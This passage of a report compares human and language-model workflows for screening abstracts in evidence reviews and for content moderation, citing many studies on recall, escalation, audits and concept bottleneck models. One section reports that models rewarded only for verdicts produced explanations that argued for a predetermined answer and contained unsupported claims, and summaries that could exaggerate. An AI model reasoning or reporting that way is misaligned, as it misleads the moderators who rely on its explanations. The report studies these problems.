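If models cannot be trusted to reject papers alone, the next decision is where in the screening process to involve a person. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides unusually detailed figures on this choice. A scoping review maps the research on a broad topic, in this case how people interpret one another's gaze. This review's criteria require judgement, because a study may track eye movements without examining their social meaning.

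The lead reviewer first removed 4,160 papers whose titles were clearly off topic. The lead reviewer then screened the remaining 1,131, four psychology students divided the same papers among themselves, and three models from OpenAI and Google screened them in seven runs, for a total of nine screenings. Each screener gave an overall decision of include, unclear or exclude, and the researchers counted "unclear" as keeping the paper. They eventually judged 316 papers eligible.

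The table shows what different arrangements would achieve. The last three rows are calculated from the published counts, assuming the reviewer would have made the same decisions under the new arrangement.

| Arrangement for the abstracts | Abstracts a person reads | Papers kept for full-text reading | Eligible papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer alone | 1,131 | 477 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0 | 493 | 82.6% |
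| Keep if the reviewer or the students keep it | 2,262 | 647 | 98.1% |
| Keep if the reviewer or GPT-5.4 keeps it | 1,131 | 648 | 97.2% |
| Keep if either of two GPT-5.4 runs keeps it | 0 | 548 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4 screens, then the reviewer checks what it kept | 493 | 322 | 68.4% |
| Two GPT-5.4 runs, with a person on disagreements | 94 | 454 to 548 | at most 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, with a person on disagreements | 433 | 387 to 820 | at most 93.4% |

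Screening works best when the reviewer and GPT-5.4 read the abstracts in parallel. The reviewer would find only three fewer eligible papers than with the students as second readers, and the number of full texts to read would be practically the same. The students spent 27 hours screening, while the GPT-5.4 run needed perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. The team would still have about 170 more full texts to read than if the reviewer had worked alone.

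Two features of the study inflate these numbers. First, the lead reviewer alone judged the full texts, so their understanding of the topic also shaped the reference standard. The students, when paired with GPT-5.4 instead, kept 93.7% of the eligible papers for the same number of full texts. Second, the researchers retrieved a full text only if at least one of four screenings had kept the paper: the reviewer's, the students', or one run each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The count therefore omits any eligible paper that all four rejected. A later run kept 13 of the 209 papers that all four had rejected, and on a second look two of those deserved a full reading.

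Pairs of models can also reach high recall, but often by keeping many irrelevant papers. Huotala and colleagues describe a system by Thode and colleagues in which two models screened each paper and either could keep it. Average recall was 99% and precision was 27%, so almost three of every four papers it kept were irrelevant. That may still be worthwhile if the alternative is to read every abstract twice.

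*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) uses a much larger test set, built by repeating the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews. The researchers dropped 8,604 of the 128,299 records (6.7%) because those records had no abstract. In a real review, someone would have to screen them another way. Figalová and colleagues cite the study as evidence that combining models with each other or with people can raise sensitivity, by an amount that depends on the review and the rule.

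Figalová and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Akinseloyin and others in which averaging the relevance scores of several cheap models worked well, but more elaborate methods, such as having models debate or adjudicate, brought no consistent benefit.

### A person checking what the model keeps

When a model screens first and a person reads only what it keeps, a relevant paper gets through only if both keep it. In the gaze review, this would have saved the reviewer from reading 638 abstracts, or about 11 hours of work, but it would have lost almost a third of the eligible papers. If the model screens alone, it is better to send everything it keeps straight to full-text reading, which retains 82.6% of the eligible papers.

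The losses would be much smaller with a more sensitive model. Elicit, the research assistant that Ought built, advertises 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity on abstracts, and 99.5% sensitivity and 70% specificity on full texts. Suppose that a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant. On these figures, Elicit would keep 97 relevant and 693 irrelevant papers after screening the abstracts, and about 97 relevant and 208 irrelevant papers after screening the full texts. A person who checked every included paper would read about 305 instead of screening 10,000.

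These are the company's own figures, and the gaze review shows how much a difficult topic can lower recall. Elicit also offers its tool as a second reviewer alongside a person, which would protect against the model's misses. For every decision, the tool gives the reason for exclusion and supporting quotes from the paper, but these help only if someone opens the excluded papers.

### A person reading only where models disagree

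Some screening systems, such as one by Hilkenmeier and colleagues (2026) that Figalová and colleagues mention, send human reviewers only the papers on which their models disagree. This saves a lot of human time, but it limits recall because reviewers never see the relevant papers that all the models wrongly exclude.

The table shows a trade-off between how much a person has to read and how many eligible papers are kept. Two runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on only 94 papers, so a person would have little to read. But both runs rejected 40 of the 316 eligible papers, so even a perfect review of the disagreements would keep only 87.3% of the eligible papers. The mistakes of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 overlapped less, which raises that maximum to 93.4%, but a person would have to read the 433 papers on which they disagreed.

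In SESR-Eval, the models agreed with one another much more than with the original reviewers. Pairs of models had an average AC1 of 0.83 on the 5% sample, while the models' verdicts had an MCC of only about 0.4 against the reviewers' decisions. Huotala and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from combining the models' votes.

### The same model on different days

The two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review used the same prompt, files and settings, and they kept nearly the same share of eligible papers (82.6% and 82.9%). However, 14 eligible papers were kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second. Comparing only the overall rates would have missed these differences.

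The lead reviewer and the students disagreed on 27.2% of the papers, compared with 8.3% for the two GPT-5.4 runs. But the model's consistency makes a second run less useful than a second person. The students found 48 eligible papers that the lead reviewer had missed, while the second run found only 15 that the first had missed.

How the researchers divided the papers also seemed to matter. Models that received about 100 papers per conversation kept more of the eligible ones than models that received all 1,131 at once:

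| Model | About 100 papers at a time | All papers at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 77.2% | 66.1% |

Splitting papers into batches differs from splitting up the decision, since the model still gives a single verdict on each paper. Smaller batches were not always better. When GPT-5.4 screened papers ten at a time within a conversation, it kept 79.7% of the eligible ones. Figalová and colleagues did not vary batch size independently of other factors, so they don't claim that it caused the differences. They recommend that researchers report the whole workflow, including the batches, because knowing which model was used is not enough to predict how a tool will perform.

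### Cochrane's guidance

Cochrane lets its authors use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review. Its position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) asks authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible.

More detailed advice followed in March 2026 as part of RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. Cochrane reproduces its five categories:

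- **Acceptable for use:** authors may use the output directly, provided they account for its limitations.
- **Human verification required:** a person checks the output before use, which typically means reading all of it.
- **Requires validation within the review:** authors may use the output if they test the tool within that review and find it good enough.
- **Exploratory and supplementary use:** the output may provide ideas or add to an established method, but not replace it.
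- **Not acceptable for use:** the tool's limitations are too serious.

Flemyng (2026) explains in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* that the current advice for all tools based on large language models is to "proceed with mitigations". Review authors must either verify the output or validate the tool within their own review. In screening, verifying every decision means reading every abstract, including those the model rejected, so the model can serve at most as a second reader. Only validation, for example on a sample that people have screened twice, could justify leaving abstracts unread.

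### The CESAR study

Cochrane is also testing tools in live reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a platform study, a design in which researchers can add or drop tools without starting again. The study compares AI-assisted abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction with the usual process, in which two people work independently. The researchers measure accuracy, time, usability and whether a tool gives the same answer twice.

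Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions for a study due to cover about 15 review updates. It has five more tools in reserve. Gerald Gartlehner, who leads the study, told Cochrane that it is the first to measure how screening and extraction errors affect a review's findings. Measuring this would help a team decide how much human checking is worth paying for, because only some missed studies change a review's conclusions.

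There is no agreed standard for how accurate a screening tool must be, so the researchers set their own limits. They stop using a tool if its sensitivity falls below 80% or the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity falls below 95%. For full-text screening, they also require a specificity of at least 50%, with the upper end of its confidence interval at 60% or higher.

The second sensitivity limit is stricter when there is more data. A tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies can continue, because its confidence interval extends above 97%, but a tool that finds 180 of 200 has to stop, because its interval ends at about 94%. The single readers in the crowd trial would also have failed, since their interval ended at 91.2%. The limit holds a tool to roughly the standard of two people, which makes sense if the tool is to replace one or both of them.

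Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later in the year, and the University for Continuing Education Krems lists 30 November as the project's end date. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) presented the study in October in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, but its results do not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

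## Content moderation

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, comments and adverts break an online platform's rules. Platforms change these rules while posts keep arriving, whereas a review team fixes its inclusion criteria before screening starts. A wrong removal silences someone who did nothing wrong, and a missed violation leaves a threat or a scam visible.

A post's content hardly changes after publication, but the moderation policy may change the next month. This gives platforms a reason, which hospitals and review teams mostly lack, to split the task. If one part of a system describes the post and another applies the policy, a new policy should require changes only to the second part.

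### Changing the policy without retraining

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) describes the usual way of automating moderation. Policy experts write guidelines, people label thousands of posts according to them, and a model learns from the labels. When the guidelines change, some of the labels become wrong, and relabelling old posts is often impractical.

Instead of splitting the task, a platform can put the text of its policy into a language model's prompt and edit that text when the policy changes. The model is still end-to-end, but the platform does not have to retrain it.

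In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 3.5 with Bluesky's own moderation system on 1,000 random posts from the social network. Bluesky's system found 12% of the harmful posts and flagged no harmless ones. Gemini, given Bluesky's full policy of about 3,000 words (Meta's has 26,000), found 67% of the harmful posts, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Its F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. The researchers labeled only 2.7% of the posts harmful, so the 12% and 67% figures are based on fewer than 30 posts.

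Given only a short description of each type of harm, the models flagged far too much content. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing Gemini past decisions instead of rules worked equally well but cost 2.7 times as much.

Palla and colleagues warn that small changes in wording or layout, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points, can change a model's verdicts. A team also cannot directly check that the model has understood the policy, so it has to compare the verdicts with experts' decisions, and experts may disagree with each other. When two models in the Bluesky study reached different verdicts, two of the researchers judged which had decided better, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when the policy changes.

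*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did test this, using a decomposed pipeline built at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. One model turns each post into a short record of its main claim, topic, type of expression and most suspicious passages. The system then finds the 16 most similar records in a library of 40,000 past cases and assigns the post the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, the post goes to a person.

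To apply a new policy, staff change the labels in the library without changing the models. The test used 50,000 posts from a domain where users set men and women against each other, and a policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of them. The pipeline did better than prompting and fine-tuning under both policies. Its precision and recall varied by risk level, reaching 86.8% and 90.1% respectively.

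The update still requires relabeling about 8,000 cases if the change affects the same share of the library as of the posts, unless a simple mapping can convert the old labels to new ones. The records also contain only what the first model flagged as potentially risky, so a new policy about something it had always left out would require a new model.

### A hate speech rule in four parts

The policy itself can also be split. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, start from the problem that labelled examples may not reveal a policy's rules. A model that has seen "Immigrants are parasites" labelled as abusive and "I love artists" labelled as harmless cannot work out from these examples how to label "Artists are parasites", because the answer depends on whether the policy protects professions, and most policies don't.

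Each rule was rewritten as a set of slots that a model fills with words from the post. A post breaks the rule against dehumanising language if three slots are filled and a fourth, for the poster's negative stance towards such language, is empty. The fourth slot protects people who quote abuse in order to reject it.

| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Dehumanising comparison | Negative stance | Verdict |
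|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are parasites | Immigrants | Immigrants | are parasites | – | Violation |
| Artists are parasites | Artists | – | are parasites | – | No violation |
| Women like me are scum? Shut up | Women | Women | are scum | Shut up | No violation |

A fixed rule derives the verdict from the slots, so a moderator who corrects a slot also corrects the verdict. (The concept bottleneck models in the next section work in a similar way.)

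Calabrese and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the rule's slots in 3,535 posts that other people had written to fool a classifier, then trained a BART model to fill the slots. The model's F1 score for judging whether a post was hateful was 74.8%, compared with about 80% for RoBERTa, an end-to-end model trained only on the verdicts. Splitting the rule into slots therefore lowered the score on the original test, and it didn't help on a harder version with misleading words added to the posts.

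The argument for the slots is that they make errors visible. The researchers trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point, and each version had an F1 between 79% and 81%. But when they tested the versions on harmless sentences that mentioned a group, such as women or gay people, the share judged correctly ranged from 21% to 61%, a difference that a platform could not have detected from the F1 scores.

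BART's mistakes were easier to diagnose. It often attached an insult to the wrong target, and it tended to label criticism of a hateful speaker as another insult. In a post about keeping foxes away from pets, it filled the target slot with "apes", a word that was not in the post. It got every slot right in only 14% of posts, so anyone relying on the slots would have had to correct them in most posts.

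Stored slots can also reduce the work of changing a policy. The researchers later reused the posts with the rules of the messaging platform Snapchat, which ban threats and harassment even against people without a protected characteristic. To account for this, they searched the harmless posts for filled threat and insult slots and reviewed only the posts that had them. Adding a newly protected group would be harder because BART had learned from labelled examples what counts as protected.

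### Describing the advert, then judging it

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, offer the most direct comparison between a split system and end-to-end fine-tuning. Working at Meta, they built a system to detect misleading adverts, meaning those whose link leads to a page that doesn't match what the advert promises. It has two parts:

- The content model looks at the advert and the linked page, including images and video, and writes a summary of 200 to 400 words for each.
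- The policy model reads the two summaries and the policy, and decides whether the advert is misleading. It never sees the advert itself.

Training alternates between the policy model and the content model. The policy model first learns to classify the summaries. The content model then writes 16 versions of each summary and is rewarded for each version that leads the policy model to the right verdict, so it gradually learns to include the details that matter. The policy model then trains on the improved summaries. A third model adds training examples by rewriting summaries of real adverts, for example by inserting a false promise.

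The researchers trained on about 120,000 adverts, most of them labelled by a larger model, and tested on about 2,000 with labels corrected by experts. Their main measure was F1 on legitimate adverts, because blocking these costs honest advertisers money.

| System | F1, legitimate adverts | Legitimate adverts passed | Misleading adverts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no training | 64.1% | 52.4% | 96.7% |
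| Two parts, no training | 64.9% | 51.7% | 97.8% |
| One model, fine-tuned | 75.3% | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| Two parts, only policy model fine-tuned | 74.2% | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 82.1% | 90.0% |
| Two parts, three rounds of training | 79.3% | 80.5% | 93.3% |
| As above, without real misleading adverts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 93.6% |

The full system beat end-to-end fine-tuning by 3.9 points. It wrongly blocked 19% of legitimate adverts, compared with 26% for fine-tuning, and caught almost the same share of misleading ones. This is a worthwhile improvement for a platform that handles millions of adverts.

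Splitting the task added almost nothing by itself. Without training, the two-part system scored 0.8 points higher than a single model. With only its policy model fine-tuned, the system scored 1.1 points lower than the fine-tuned single model. The gain appeared only after three rounds of alternating training, which used more computation and more training material than fine-tuning did. The full system also needs two model calls per advert instead of one.

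The size of the gain is uncertain too. F1 was 74.8% after the first round, 72.3% after the second and 79.3% after the third. The 7-point rise between the last two rounds is larger than the lead over fine-tuning, and Ahmed and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A second training run could plausibly produce a larger lead or a much smaller one.

### When the policy is new

A new policy usually starts with few examples of violations. Ahmed and colleagues simulated this by removing every misleading advert from the training data. The third model generated violations to replace them by altering summaries of legitimate adverts. F1 fell by only one point, to 78.2%, and was still higher than the score from end-to-end fine-tuning on all the real examples.

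The best argument for the split in the study is that the intermediate text step produces a paragraph that is easy to rewrite, whereas a convincing video advert together with a deceptive web page is hard to fake. A platform could therefore start enforcing a rule as soon as it had collected some legitimate adverts.

However, this experiment used the same policy with its violations hidden, so it did not test a system trained under one policy and then switched to another. The training method may even make switching harder, because it rewards the content model for mentioning whatever is needed to apply the current policy. If a later rule banned unproven health claims, summaries tuned for detecting mismatched links might omit those claims, and the policy model could not recover them. The platform would then have to retrain the content model as well, which the split was meant to avoid.

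Reviewers can also read and correct the summaries, but they need to know that the summaries are accurate. The reward depends only on the verdict, so if an advert is misleading, a summary that exaggerates the mismatch gets the same reward as an accurate one. Ahmed and colleagues considered adding a reward for accurate summaries but decided that a penalty for drifting too far from the original model was enough. They evaluated the system only by its verdicts. A platform that plans to show the summaries to moderators should first check a sample against the adverts.

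### Training one model to apply the policy

Another team at Meta used a single model for the whole task. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a model the post and the policy, had it reason through the policy step by step, and rewarded it for reaching the right verdict. They tested this on three of Meta's own moderation tasks.

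A model trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred posts often matched or beat one fine-tuned on tens of thousands. In one task, training on 61 posts gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. The researchers chose those 61 because the untrained model gave different answers to them on different attempts, so they were neither too easy nor too hard.

This weakens the case for a two-part system. At Meta, policy writers label a few hundred examples when they define a new rule, but collecting a few thousand good labels takes several months. If the first few hundred are enough to train a single model, it can be ready almost as soon as the rule is. The two-part system still has an advantage when nobody has real violations to label.

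However, rewarding only the verdict shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little more than "true" or "false". When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked examples first, the explanations kept their form, but the model used them to argue for a verdict rather than to reach it, and they more often contained claims that the policy or the post did not support.

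Liu and colleagues improved this by also rewarding explanations of a suitable length and having a second model grade the reasoning against a list of questions. On one task, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The method resembles Ought's proposal to supervise the process, except that a model does most of the supervising. The results also suggest that a developer can get some of the benefit of separate steps by grading them in training, without separating them when the system runs. But a moderator still can't correct one step and have the system update its verdict to match.

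Neither team tested its system on the other's task. Ahmed and colleagues included a single model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 72.4%, but they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues had found that such rewards soon stop producing improvements. The two-part system has therefore outperformed a weak version of its main alternative, and a fair test would also give the single model the graded reasoning.

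### Showing moderators the parts of a violation

People still judge the posts that automatic systems cannot settle, along with users' reports and appeals. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether the slots from the 2022 study help them. The participants were 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 under each of three conditions:

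- the post alone
- the post with a generic explanation, which was the text of the rule it supposedly broke
- the post with a structured explanation, which highlighted the target, the protected characteristic and the abusive words.

The order of the conditions varied between moderators. The explanations came from the human annotations because the best available model was too unreliable. To imitate a system that makes mistakes, the study included some wrong explanations. Ten percent of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation saying they did, and another 10% broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation.

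| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Change in accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and structured explanations saved 7.4% of their time. Generic explanations saved no time, presumably because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations, and only 8% said they had consistently used the generic ones. Structured explanations slowed three moderators down, but all three had seen them first, while still getting used to the unfamiliar posts, so the true saving may be slightly larger.

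The explanation saves a small amount of time, 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, which is worth about 0.7 cents per post at a wage of $20 an hour. It saves money overall only if producing it costs less than that.

Structured explanations did not make the professional moderators more accurate, which is the result that matters most for catching errors. Individual accuracy without explanations ranged from 73% to 92%, so there was room for improvement, but the reference labels came from crowdworkers, and some of the moderators' "errors" may have been correct. Accuracy did not drop significantly on harmless posts or on posts with the wrong explanation, whereas earlier research found that wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds. The moderators said they still read the whole post for context, which probably protected them from wrong explanations but also limited the time they could save.

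The moderators in the study could see the intermediate answers but could not correct them. They judged only the post, so the study tested final review rather than stage review.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A platform can save much more time by not showing people most posts at all. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's verdict is wrong, so that only the doubtful ones go to a person. It uses three kinds of signal:

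- **Answer probabilities.** These include the probability of the chosen answer, its lead over the runner-up, and how widely the probability spreads over other answers.
- **Stated confidence.** The model gives a number from 0 to 100 and a rating from "very low" to "very high".
- **Reasons for doubt.** Besides "yes" and "no", the model can answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the definition is.

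The third kind of signal distinguishes uncertainty about the post from uncertainty about the policy. Cases with unclear evidence go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear definition means that someone should fix the policy. All three kinds of signal reduced costs, and the answer probabilities generally contributed most.

The second model is a ridge regression, which adds up the signals using weights learned from verdicts already known to be right or wrong. It estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, and if that probability is below a threshold, the verdict goes to a person.

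The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on 900 moderation decisions, 150 of them wrong. The simple rule escalates a decision whenever the top label's lead over the runner-up is small. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the published scores, and the accuracy column assumes that reviewers are always right.

| Escalation | Sent to people | Errors caught | Errors missed | Accuracy afterwards | Errors caught per 100 reviews |
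|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 150 | 83.3% | – |
| Simple rule | 331 | 117 | 33 | 96.3% | 35 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 45 | 95.0% | 71 |

Choosing posts at random would catch 17 errors per 100 reviews, so the second model is about four times as efficient as random selection and twice as efficient as the simple rule. But it misses 12 more errors than the simple rule does, because it sends fewer than half as many posts for human review.

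Whether this saves money depends on L, the cost of an undetected error, and R, the cost of a review. If m errors go undetected, reviewers catch h errors, and they check u correct verdicts unnecessarily, Bachar and colleagues calculate the cost as

C = m·L + h·(R − L) + u·R

They set R at about 0.64 L and choose the threshold that minimises C on separate examples. On this measure, the second model cut the cost by 71%, from $132 with the simple rule to $38.

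That figure is too favourable because the formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. Catching an error removes it from the first term, and the second term subtracts L for it again. Without the double counting, the total is m·L + (h + u)·R. In units of L, this is 150 without escalation, 245 with the simple rule and 140 with the second model. Compared with no escalation, the second model therefore lowers the total by about 7%, and the simple rule raises it.

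If reviewers are always right, the break-even error rate from the section on errors and costs is R/L, which is 64% here. Of the verdicts the second model escalated, 71% were wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, only 58% were wrong, which is below the break-even rate, so trusting every verdict would have been cheaper.

In few serious decisions is the ratio of review cost to error cost as high as 0.64. If a review cost a twentieth as much as an error, the totals would be 150, 50 and 52, so both kinds of escalation would save about two thirds. The second model is therefore most valuable when reviewers' time is scarce, because when errors are very expensive, a platform can do about as well with the simple rule and more reviewers.

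Results were less consistent on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The second model helped with some language models, but with three open ones it did no better than the simple rule. It also needs labelled examples for each model and task.

### Errors that nobody sees

After escalation in the GPT-4o mini example, 45 of the 752 verdicts that the system kept were wrong. The second model had judged them likely to be right, so no reviewer would see them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the videos, the second model sent 20 of about 290 verdicts to people and caught roughly 8 of the 45 errors. A reviewer who saw only those 20 cases could not tell how many errors remained.

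Models often make errors with high confidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its confidence was far too high on those items. The models tested were small. Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can be just as confident when they are wrong.

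A standard correction, which rescales a model's confidence to match how often it is right, reduced the mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But rescaling doesn't change how posts rank by confidence, so a team that can review only the least confident tenth will review the same posts as before and miss the same errors.

Reasoning can make a model's overconfidence worse. Liu and colleagues found that a model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before it gives its verdict, so the verdict's probability is close to 0 or 1 whether or not it is right. Bachar and colleagues stopped using written reasoning because it inflated confidence. Liu and colleagues got more useful scores by averaging over several attempts, or by asking for a first verdict, then answers to specific questions, then a final verdict. On one task, the second method raised the share of violations the model could find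 at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

Escalating to a stronger model also misses posts that the smaller model confidently misjudges, so those posts reach neither the large model nor a person. Large models are often too slow and expensive to check every post, so platforms use them mainly for cases that are difficult for smaller models, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Lu and colleagues' case library partly addresses this problem by escalating posts that resemble no earlier case, but it cannot help when a post closely resembles the wrong cases.

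The remedy is for people to audit a random sample of all verdicts, however confident the system was. In the GPT-4o mini example, checking 100 of the 752 kept verdicts would turn up about six errors, showing that the system's error rate was well above zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much of a platform's content breaks its rules, in which people check a random selection of the model's labels every day. The team also regularly retests the model on fresh expert-labelled examples to detect changes in the policy, the content or the model.

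Audits are less efficient when violations are rare. In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 missed a third of the harmful posts, and the missed posts made up about 0.9% of all posts. An audit of 1,000 posts that it had passed would find about nine harmful ones. At 18 seconds per post, the audit would take five hours, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of passed posts that are harmful would still run from about 0.4% to 1.7%. A platform can find more errors for the same effort by sampling risky kinds of post more heavily, provided that every post has some chance of selection and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances.

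If auditors wrongly overturn 1% of correct verdicts, as in the earlier examples, they will also report about ten false errors. Before launch, the prevalence team compares its model with the majority verdict of three people, which it found differs measurably from a single person's verdict. An auditing team could have one person check every sampled post and two more check only the apparent errors.

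The audited posts are also the right data for retraining the model that decides what to escalate. If it is trained only on verdicts it escalated, its training data will include no errors that it was confident about.

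## Detecting depression and intellectual disability in free text

Calabrese and colleagues could use a fixed rule to decide whether a post was hate speech because the platform's policy defines a violation. No written rule defines how to infer depression from the complaints and habits in someone's posts. A pipeline can still identify the evidence and reach a verdict in separate steps if a model learns both steps from examples, as in concept bottleneck models.

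### From text to concepts to verdict

A concept bottleneck model has two functions. The first, g, turns the text x into scores for a list of named features, or concepts. The second, f, turns those scores into the verdict:

verdict = f(g(x))

Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews using three concepts, each scored +1, 0 or −1. A function f multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds the results, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Because f receives only the concept scores, a person can change one and rerun f to get a new verdict.

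| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 0.6 | +1 | +1 |
| Service | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value for money | 0.8 | −1 | +1 |
| Weighted total | | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The customer had joked that prices this low must be a mistake, and the model scored the joke as a complaint. Once a person corrects that score, the verdict changes from negative to positive.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared ways of training the two functions. In separate training, g learns to predict concept labels that people have supplied, and f learns to predict the verdict from those same labels. In joint training, both functions learn together by minimising

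error in the verdict + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary end-to-end model whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. Joint training lets g adjust the concept scores in whatever way helps the verdict, which can raise accuracy but also make the scores harder to interpret.

Koh and colleagues tested these models on images. When identifying 200 bird species, the end-to-end model was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the separately trained model 24.0%. When grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, all the concept models did slightly better than the end-to-end model.

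To test corrections, a program replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The separately trained model gained most when the program corrected all ten, probably because its f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, had learned from true concepts. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. These results are an optimistic estimate of the benefit of human review because the program never made a mistake.

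### Accuracy on text

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so later systems have language models do it. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look at texts that the current model misclassified and propose a concept that would tell them apart. The system kept the concept if it improved accuracy, and repeated the process 30 times. GPT-4 then answered a question about each concept for every new text and quoted supporting passages, and a weighted sum of the answers determined the classification.

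| Average accuracy | Sentiment (3 datasets) | Other tasks (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept model using GPT-4 | 89.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4, up to 10 examples | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 82.3% |

The concept model learned from about 250 labelled texts and needed one GPT-4 call per concept, so its lead over GPT-4 on sentiment does not show that splitting the task helped. It fell furthest behind on fake news, where its accuracy was 75.5% and fine-tuned GPT-3.5's was 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that such tasks don't break down into independent parts, since whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

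GPT-4's concept answers were also less reliable for fake news, matching people's answers only 55% of the time on a typical concept, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews. For one fake news concept, GPT-4 had to judge whether the text stood up to fact-checking without access to any outside source. A reviewer would have to correct many of the fake news answers before the verdict could be trusted.

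In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to list concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and a cheaper model to score how similar each training text was to each concept. This avoided paying for a call per concept. They then adjusted the scores and trained a language model to predict them and a final layer to classify the text. On four datasets of reviews, news and Wikipedia text, with 208 to 476 concepts each, accuracy was within 0.6 points of an unrestricted RoBERTa model. Without the adjustment, it was 0.9 to 5 points lower.

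Both studies mostly use datasets for tasks that are easier and less consequential than diagnosis. They show that a concept model can match an end-to-end model when the concepts cover what matters, as they plausibly do in a restaurant review.

### Nine symptoms of depression

Clinicians have already listed symptoms of depression in the PHQ-9, a screening questionnaire that asks how often a patient has had each of nine kinds of symptom, including poor sleep, low mood and thoughts of self-harm. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) trained one detector per symptom and another model that uses the detectors' output to predict whether a Reddit user is depressed.

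They had no posts labeled for symptoms to train on, so they wrote search patterns such as "can't sleep" and collected matching posts. They filtered out some of these, including posts about other people's symptoms and posts with a cheerful tone. They kept the symptom detectors fixed while training the depression model so that the detectors would keep detecting only symptoms.

The researchers compared this with BERT, a language model that could use anything in the posts. They also tried three variants. One counted matching phrases, another passed on a list of numbers from inside each detector instead of a single score, and the third added a tenth feature that could learn any useful signal. They trained each model on one of three Reddit datasets and tested it on all three. The table averages the published F1 scores.

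| Model | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, unrestricted | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Nine symptoms and a free feature | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Nine symptoms, longer lists of numbers | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nine symptoms, one score each | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Counting symptom phrases | 0.40 | 0.39 |

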